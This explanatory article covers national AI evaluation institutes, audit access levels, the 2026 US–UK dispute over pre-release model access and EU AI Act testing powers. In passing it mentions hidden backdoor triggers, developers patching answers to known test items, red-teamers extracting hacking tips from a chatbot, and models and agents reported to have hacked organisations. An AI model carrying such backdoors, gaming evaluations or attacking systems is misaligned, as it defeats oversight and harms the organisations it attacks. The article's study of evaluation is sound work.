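# Can national AI evaluation institutes and benchmarks be independent of frontier developers and the US-centred research community?

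## What national AI evaluation bodies do and what independence means

National AI evaluation institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence models and develop methods for testing them. Most are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first two in late 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union had formed a network. Most of the models that interest these bodies come from a few American companies. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are known as frontier developers, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (a London laboratory that Google owns). An institute in Tokyo or Nairobi therefore has to study foreign models, and it often uses foreign test questions, software and methods too. People disagree about how far such an institute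 can form and publish its own judgements.

### How a test runs from start to finish

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model or system can do, how safely it behaves, or how well it works in a given setting. The model is the trained network, and the system is the whole product, including the model and its filters, instructions and tools. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models, though many researchers call any single test a benchmark.

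The health ministry of a small European country might ask the national institute to find out whether chatbots give safe advice about medicine doses in the national language. The institute could work from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test a model they neither built nor sell. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), to which the main national institutes belong.

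Someone has to decide which harms an evaluation body tests for. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) prioritises chemical and biological misuse, cyber attacks, effects on society such as manipulation and bad advice, and AI systems that act on their own. The government of a country with few doctors and many smartphones might well put bad medical advice first.

The institute then has to turn "safe advice" into something it can measure. The Network wants evaluators to define this "measurement construct" before they run any tests, and to acknowledge what it leaves out. The institute might measure how often the chatbot gives a dose that a pharmacist would accept when asked about fifty common medicines. This would leave out interactions between drugs.

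The institute can borrow questions from an existing benchmark, the only route the Network's guide covers, or pay pharmacists to write new ones. Borrowing is cheap, but an old benchmark may be too easy to separate good models, and the models may have been trained on its questions, which would inflate their scores. Keeping questions private reduces this leakage, but outsiders then cannot check them. Suppose the pharmacists write 400 questions.

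An institute needs access to a model to test it. If the model is already on sale, the institute can pay for access through an API, the interface through which customers' programs send queries. Pre-release access, permission to test a model before its developer releases it, depends on the developer's consent unless a law provides for it. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model and test it without the developer's permission.

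A model's score depends a good deal on how evaluators ask the questions. They adjust the wording and settings until the model performs at the level their purpose calls for, which is known as capability elicitation. The standard mistake is to tune on the same questions used for the reported score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five items for experimenting and 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and holding back 20 to 30 per cent until the final run. With 400 questions, the published figure would rest on a small sample of about 100. The institute would ask each question several times, because answers vary between runs even at the setting that should remove randomness, and would keep complete logs.

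Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but free text requires either pharmacists' time or an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The Network tells evaluators to check such a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. It also warns that automating the scoring encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. The judge in the medicine test must read the national language well enough to detect a misplaced decimal point, which an institute cannot confirm by checking the judge only in English.

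The last step is publication. ISED, the Canadian federal department for innovation, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to describe the context of use in enough detail for readers to judge how far a result applies to other settings. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members of the Network agree that a report should let others repeat the test and should explain its uncertainties. They have not settled what to disclose when the method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

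### From Bletchley to the Network

The institutes grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and the United States each announced an institute around the summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up theirs during 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The EU takes part through the AI Office, a department of the European Commission.

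In December 2025 the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, and adopted the network's present name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's appointment to the new role of Network Coordinator. The membership stayed the same. The British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their own names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

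It is harder to tell how much the renaming changed the work. The Network now describes its work as the science of measurement, and its first guidance document, which UK AISI says was finished in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul, mostly covers capability tests that can be scored automatically. The document excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, as well as tests of AI agents, of a model's inclination to misbehave, and of how much a model helps a person to do harm. The Network explains, quite plausibly, that new evaluators are likely to run automated tests first and that later documents may cover the rest, though the exclusions could also be read as a retreat from safety.

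### Developers, Washington and the research community

An institute can depend on the developers it tests, on the US government, and on the research community that produces its methods. People often talk about "independence" without distinguishing these, although each kind of dependence works through a different channel.

Developers hold the models, logs and data that a test needs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that this lets frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. They belong to evaluation organisations and have a stake in the argument, but the mechanism is hardly controversial. Refusing payment does not remove this dependence. METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses frontier models, takes no compensation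 for its risk assessments, yet companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free usage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that even after letting an evaluator in, a developer can undermine the assessment if it has too much power over the evaluator's notes and records.

The US government matters because the companies answer to American law and officials, as the UK institute's loss of access in 2026 showed. Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals before Congress to license those who assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. A discussion draft of June 2026 would make CAISI mainly responsible for licensing, and the FRONTIER AI Act of July 2026 would give that role to the Department of Commerce. Neither is law, but either would let the US government decide which evaluators count as qualified in the country that produces most of the models.

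The US-centred research community means the researchers, funders, conferences, datasets and software, mostly at American institutions, from which evaluation methods spread. It can influence a foreign institute without anyone there seeking control, because a team short of time will use an existing dataset and adopt its makers' assumptions about what makes a good answer. The Network's guide follows NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, at almost every step, and METR gives technical help to the EU AI Office. However, the two software packages that the Network recommends for running tests, Inspect and Moonshot, come from Britain and Singapore.

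Suppose the medicine-dose institute downloads an open-weight model from a French company and runs it on a national supercomputer, with money from its own parliament. No American company or official can stop the test. But the pharmacists are too expensive, so the institute translates an American medical benchmark and keeps its American brand names and prescribing habits. The published results then measure how well the model follows American medical practice in translation.

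A year later, the funding arrives and local pharmacists write all the questions. By then, the ministry is worried about an American model due out in the spring. The institute now controls its methods but no longer controls its access, because the developer may refuse early access or grant it only if it can read the report first, and officials in Washington may have views of their own.

### The PAAI framework

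*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep testing. For example, a team that can publish freely but relies on computing credits that will soon expire meets the condition on judgement but not the one on continuity.

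The framework's name, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power has two parts.

*Design authority* is control over what an evaluation tests, which harms and metrics count, how results are scored and who writes them up. Adan and colleagues divide it into framework authority, the power to set those rules, and content authority, the power only to contribute tasks, data or languages within rules that somebody else has set. An institute that writes questions for another institute's scoring scheme has only content authority, even if the questions are excellent.

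*Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that an evaluation runs on. The paper counts this authority as the evaluator's if it controls the resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A grant from a charitable foundation therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from a cloud company count as partial control. This rule is generous to grants, because an evaluator that depends on American philanthropy would score well even if its agenda drifted towards what American foundations like to fund.

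Access covers who is eligible, how long the arrangement lasts and whether it renews, what the evaluator may publish, and whether the evaluator runs the model itself or works on outputs that someone else has produced. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and large enough for its purpose and fits the place it claims to describe. The translated American benchmark might be rigorous but still fit poorly. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose its targets without a provider's approval, publish freely, continue its work across new model releases, and attack a model hard without risking its access. Adan and colleagues record credit separately, since being named as a co-author of a report does not show that someone could have run the test.

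Crossing the two kinds of authority gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | What the medicine-dose institute would be doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or in part | Others | Translating questions and marking answers for another institute's test |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | Writing its own test and running it on credits that a company can withdraw |
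| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Writing its own test and running it on its own machines while the budget lasts |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | Running another institute's test on its own machines |

No cell represents unconstrained independence, which seems realistic. The labels also separate problems that can look alike. More computing time would help an institute in dependent innovation, provided nobody could take it away, but it would do little for one in extractive collaboration, where other people choose the questions.

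The framework's main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that it counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. This makes the link it finds between independence and control of infrastructure partly true by definition. The framework also leaves out legal protection for evaluators. Its definition of independence names developers and infrastructure providers as sources of undue influence but has no separate category for foreign governments. A government that blocks access can be classed under infrastructure authority, but the remedy is then diplomatic or legal, not more computers or a better contract.

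### The AEF-1 standard

PAAI describes an evaluator's standing arrangements. For a single evaluation the closest thing to a yardstick is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued in December 2025 under the title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator needs:

- technical access to the model, at the very least the freedom to put open-ended queries to it and ideally access to its internals;
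- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, beyond one scripted run;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- analytic autonomy, meaning its own say over scope, methods and the presentation of results.

The standard also covers openness about methods. Adan and colleagues note that few academic evaluations would document all of this. The condition on time reflects a current complaint, as Kalkar and colleagues list very short deadlines among the constraints that developers impose on outside evaluators. Organisations with their own infrastructure drafted most of AEF-1. It is written for evaluators that already have access to a model, so it offers little guidance to an institute that cannot obtain one.

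### What inputs and outputs cannot show

AEF-1 sets querying a model as its minimum level of access and looking inside the model as its ideal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for these levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the trained parameters), activations (the internal signals while it processes a query) and gradients (which show how a small change would alter the result), and lets the evaluator train it further. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper adds its own term, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

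Black-box testing cannot cover every possible input, so evaluators try the ones they think of and may miss the failures that matter. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, which black-box testers will find only if they happen to try the trigger. Access to a model's gradients lets evaluators search systematically for damaging inputs. Further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out harmful abilities that the model has but does not normally display.

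It can also be hard to tell from outside which part of a system produced a response. If the chatbot declines to name a lethal dose, the medicine-dose institute cannot tell whether the model itself declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters a lot if a later customer gets the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

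*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger forms of access, and shows how the system actually behaves. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither holds that queries are worthless or always sufficient. Whether queries are enough depends on the property being tested. For medicine doses, querying the product that patients use is close to the ideal experiment. But if the claim is that a model has no hidden ability to help with a biological weapon, a set of outputs that shows no such ability is weak evidence.

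A national institute can study the internals of an open-weight model without anyone's permission, though it still lacks the training data and the developer's internal findings. For closed models, Casper and colleagues propose a compromise they call de facto white-box access. The evaluator can run any analysis it likes on the model indirectly but cannot copy the parameters, which addresses developers' fear of theft.

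Their account of practice dates from January 2024, when, as far as the public knew, almost all outside audits of the leading closed models were black-box. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what those evaluators may publish.

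## The 2026 dispute over who may test American models

Britain's institute had the best claim of any foreign institute to test American models early. But in September 2026 it had no access to Anthropic's strongest model, and newspapers reported that the White House wanted it to wait for others. In October, a British minister announced that access was back. Much of the story comes from anonymous officials, and accounts differ on whether Anthropic or the US government made the decision.

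### Britain's money, staff and agreements

By May 2026, UK AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The funding covers several years. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This implies a British budget of roughly £60 million a year.

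UK AISI's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000, and many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. The institute reported in February 2024 that it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.

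The companies benefit too, because the institute's red team attacks their models to find holes in the safeguards and tells them what it finds, and they try to fix the holes. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, The New York Times reported in the same profile. By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

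No British law obliges a developer to take part in testing. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that the work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the companies. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work on safeguards with the British and American institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. However, AISI has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models.

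The government is also secretive about what the institute tests. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about which companies had provided early access, Narayan (2026) said the government does not give "a running commentary" on the matter. This may well suit the companies, but it also means that outsiders cannot easily tell when access has stopped. In September the public heard from the press that it had.

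### Mythos in London and Brussels

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and the institute published its findings six days after the announcement. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government confirmed that the institute had tested Mythos and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. The institute also shortened its estimate of how long frontier capabilities take to double, from eight months to four.

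Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute and that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The European Commission had no access to Mythos, even though it had the AI Act. It had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not speculate on whether access would follow and avoided saying whether the Commission had formally asked for it. OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted. Regnier welcomed the offer but could not yet say whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, or another part of the Commission would receive the model.

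In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. Months of argument over the type and scope of access followed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then the US government had also become involved.

### American restrictions from June

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework, which it described as voluntary, for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off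 worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in New York.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI said only customers approved by the administration would get its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI complied with the administration's request but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the single unnamed source behind Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

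The arrangement then became stricter, although its legal basis stayed vague. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the companies would need explicit government approval for their lists of trusted partners, while a White House official said that the government did not approve releases and that participation was voluntary. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the administration had decided in August to show its testing framework only to participating companies. Allied governments therefore could not look up whether or when their own institutes might get access to a model.

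ENISA had received Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Regnier confirmed this on the record, and also confirmed that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had launched that version on 1 September, so the agency was already testing a superseded model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The Financial Times had already reported that Anthropic was withholding the model, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

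The best evidence on this point is a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Britain had therefore lost access to one model from one company, rather than to American models in general.

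On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official, also unnamed, defended the request to Politico. Neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation. The Indian Express pointed out that British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

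Testers without special access could still have used models on general sale, but they would have tested them later and in less depth, because paying customers get a model only after release and with its safeguards switched on. Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved partners, so other testers could not simply buy access.

### Did Anthropic or Washington decide?

Early reports described the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's choice. Jones and ITPro wrote that the company did not submit the model, and British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Later reports traced the decision to the US government. LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* that Washington's request "led Anthropic to stop UK officials" from reviewing the model.

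Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint, but that statement does not explain who decided on the restriction. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. That report is compatible with de Zoete's letter, since Anthropic could have told the institute that every foreign body was excluded without saying why.

It is also unclear whether the policy applied to Mythos 5.1, because Politico's report appeared three weeks after that model came out and concerned the models launched on 22 September. The unnamed official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model", which would include Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Either American reviewers had finished with Astra first, or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

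On balance, the government looks like the more important party. In June it forced Anthropic to shut down its two newest models, and by the summer it reportedly wanted to approve partner lists. A company in that position has little reason to refuse even a voluntary request, or to wait for one before leaving foreigners off the list. Still, nobody has said on the record that Washington told Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from the British.

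### The American security argument

The US government had a serious reason to go first. The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and take steps to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, anyone who gets it early can exploit those flaws before they are fixed, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. UK AISI's tests in April supported the view that Mythos could find such flaws. Over the summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

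Testing adds to the risk because evaluators often want a model without its usual safeguards, so a foreign institute may hold a more dangerous version than any customer does. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it received, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

This argument supports giving the United States access a few weeks before other countries. It is a weaker reason to deny UK AISI access to a model that some American organisations are already using. Britain also has networks to repair, and its institute reports the weaknesses it finds to the developers. The official's other reason, that "they're American companies", concerns who owns the technology and has little to do with security.

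Waiting would also be easier to accept if the Americans published what they found. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal. His office also reportedly asked the companies to hold models back from Britain. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that governments do not want to depend on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments, but the British government may have nothing else while its institute waits.

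### The October reversal and the tests since

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied Washington for the change. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives.

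The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September reports were about OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so his announcement did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that the tests would go ahead.

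The institute provided firmer evidence on 1 December, when it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that the institute had worked on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The institute also had deeper access than the public, because the models it tested lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyber attacks.

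The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company with valuable research to steal. UK AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, which made the attack easier, but the institute considers the results a minimum because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

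OpenAI has confirmed that it gave the institute early access, but it is less clear whether Anthropic did. Neither Narayan's announcement nor the December results named an Anthropic model, although the institute plans to run Zero Energy on models from other companies.

The government has meanwhile committed more money, with £500 million in the autumn Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement does not give the institute's share. Burnham has so far only asked the AI companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards.

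He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which may be the most they can get from Britain. According to UK AISI, its May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute covers best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings, whereas its 2024 agreement with the Americans had included access to models. The accounts of April and September imply that none of the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and India had Mythos when it was announced, or Mythos 5.1 when it launched. They don't show whether those institutes received other American models before release.

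### What Britain's budget could and could not buy

Money and skill seem to have earned Britain its place among the testers in April. The EU had a much larger market and a law on its side, but it waited until September for a version that Britain would probably have considered old. Money and skill may not be the only reasons for the difference, though. UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it has close ties to British intelligence. It also cannot fine anybody, which may have made its involvement easier to accept than the Commission's.

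In September, nationality mattered more than these advantages. Anthropic shared Mythos 5.1 with American testing bodies, ITPro reported, even though the main American institute has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Doubling UK AISI's staff would not have changed the outcome, because its agreements were with the companies and the objection apparently came from the US government.

The remedy depended on political influence. Britain could send a minister to lobby a close ally and had a king to host the executives, but its own minister still would not promise that the result would last. A smaller country with an equally competent institute might find it harder to regain access. An August white paper, described in University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), had already concluded from the June directive that the US government can order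 American models out of service. The paper is about infrastructure that runs on these models, but an institute that tests them is exposed to the same risk.

Even if it were cut off completely, the AI Security Institute could still download and test open-weight models. It found that two recent such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. If capabilities double every four months, as the institute estimated in April, testers limited to open models would be between one and two doublings behind the frontier.

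## The European Union's legal power to evaluate models

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the European Commission could only ask for access to it. The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses to let it test a model.

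According to the text of Article 88 on the legal site Springlex, the Commission has exclusive authority to supervise developers of general-purpose models and must entrust the work to its AI Office. A national institute in Paris or Madrid therefore still has to negotiate for access, as the British institute does.

### Documents, access and fines

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 in the European Commission's online text of the Act, it may ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires the developer to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, list what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It does not need to suspect a breach to make a request, but it gets only the developer's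 account of its own tests.

Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to run tests itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. It may then test a model if the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It does not have to request documents before investigating systemic risks. The Commission may demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

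That wording left the depth of access open to dispute. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, settled much of the question. The Commission may now demand the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and whatever the developer's own employees can access. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, which helps keep test questions secret. On paper, these terms go well beyond what Britain's agreements seem to provide.

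The regulation does not require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation, and the experts must promise to protect any sensitive information they receive. UK AISI, by contrast, published its findings on Mythos within a week.

Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the ceiling would be €600 million. The same ceiling applies to ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The whole process could easily take longer than the commercial life of the model in dispute.

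The Commission has quicker tools. Under Article 93, it can request changes that reduce the risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, and it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement. A developer with many European customers would probably fear being kept off the market more than the fine.

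### The Scientific Panel

Outside experts can prompt the Office to evaluate a model. Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts, may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or qualifies as a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Article 18 of the panel's rules (also on Springlex) requires the support of a simple majority of members, or 31 votes if all the seats are filled. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to.

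The Commission appoints members for renewable two-year terms and allows at most three nationals of any country, according to its page *AI Scientific Panel*. Only two members are American, but nationality is a poor guide to professional ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which seven panel members helped to write, lists Michael Chen at METR, the Californian evaluator, and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, a London one. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which leads one of the AI Office's evaluation contracts.

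The members file declarations of interest, and none of these ties is improper in itself. Few people understand frontier evaluations well enough to judge them, and most of them know each other. A panel that excluded them all would be more detached but probably less useful. However, the panel may share the blind spots of the people whose methods it reviews.

### External testing under the Code of Practice

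The AI Office cannot test everything, so outside evaluation depends heavily on whom developers invite. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but does not clearly require them to use outside evaluators. The commitment to do so comes from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act, and most of the relevant ones have, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

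A signatory agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, and to give them adequate access, information and time. There are two main exceptions. The signatory can skip external testing if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip external testing if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days.

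The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, although the developer supplies most of the evidence of similarity. The exception for failed searches is more worrying because few evaluators have the right skills and the developer decides whom to appoint. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

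The Commission has stricter rules for experts it appoints itself. Under the July regulation, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. An automatic bar might have excluded many of the evaluators with recent experience of frontier models.

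### Forty specialists on EU salaries

Shortly before the new powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave these figures in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament. UK AISI had about twice as many staff as the AI safety unit but had no law to enforce.

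The Office was slow to fill its senior safety posts. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, from the think tank CFG, criticised the Office for having neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. In less than three months, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies. Both EU posts were still vacant in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recent advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, which is decent pay for an academic but far below what AI companies offer.

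Still, the Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. Low pay has not kept everybody away, but it may make it harder to replace staff who leave for a company offering several times as much.

### Who won the contracts

The Office also buys outside expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help worth €9 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The tender had six lots, five of them for particular kinds of risk. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post that urged safety researchers to bid, put the lot for cyber attacks at €2 million, those for loss of control over AI and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at €1.8 million each, and the one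 for harmful manipulation at €1.2 million. The CBRN work lasts three years, so its budget is about €600,000 a year, which would not pay for many specialists.

FAR.AI, a non-profit from Berkeley, California, won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, from Cambridge, Massachusetts, and SaferAI, from Paris. Its subcontractors include GovAI, a London research centre. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026), the group will adapt existing tests, attack models to see how far they help a would-be attacker, brief the Commission on new developments, and hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how an attack might happen and how much risk is too much. FAR.AI will also attack models for the manipulation lot, as a subcontractor. Technopolis Group, a European consultancy, is working on the lot for risks to society, according to its *AI safety project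 work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

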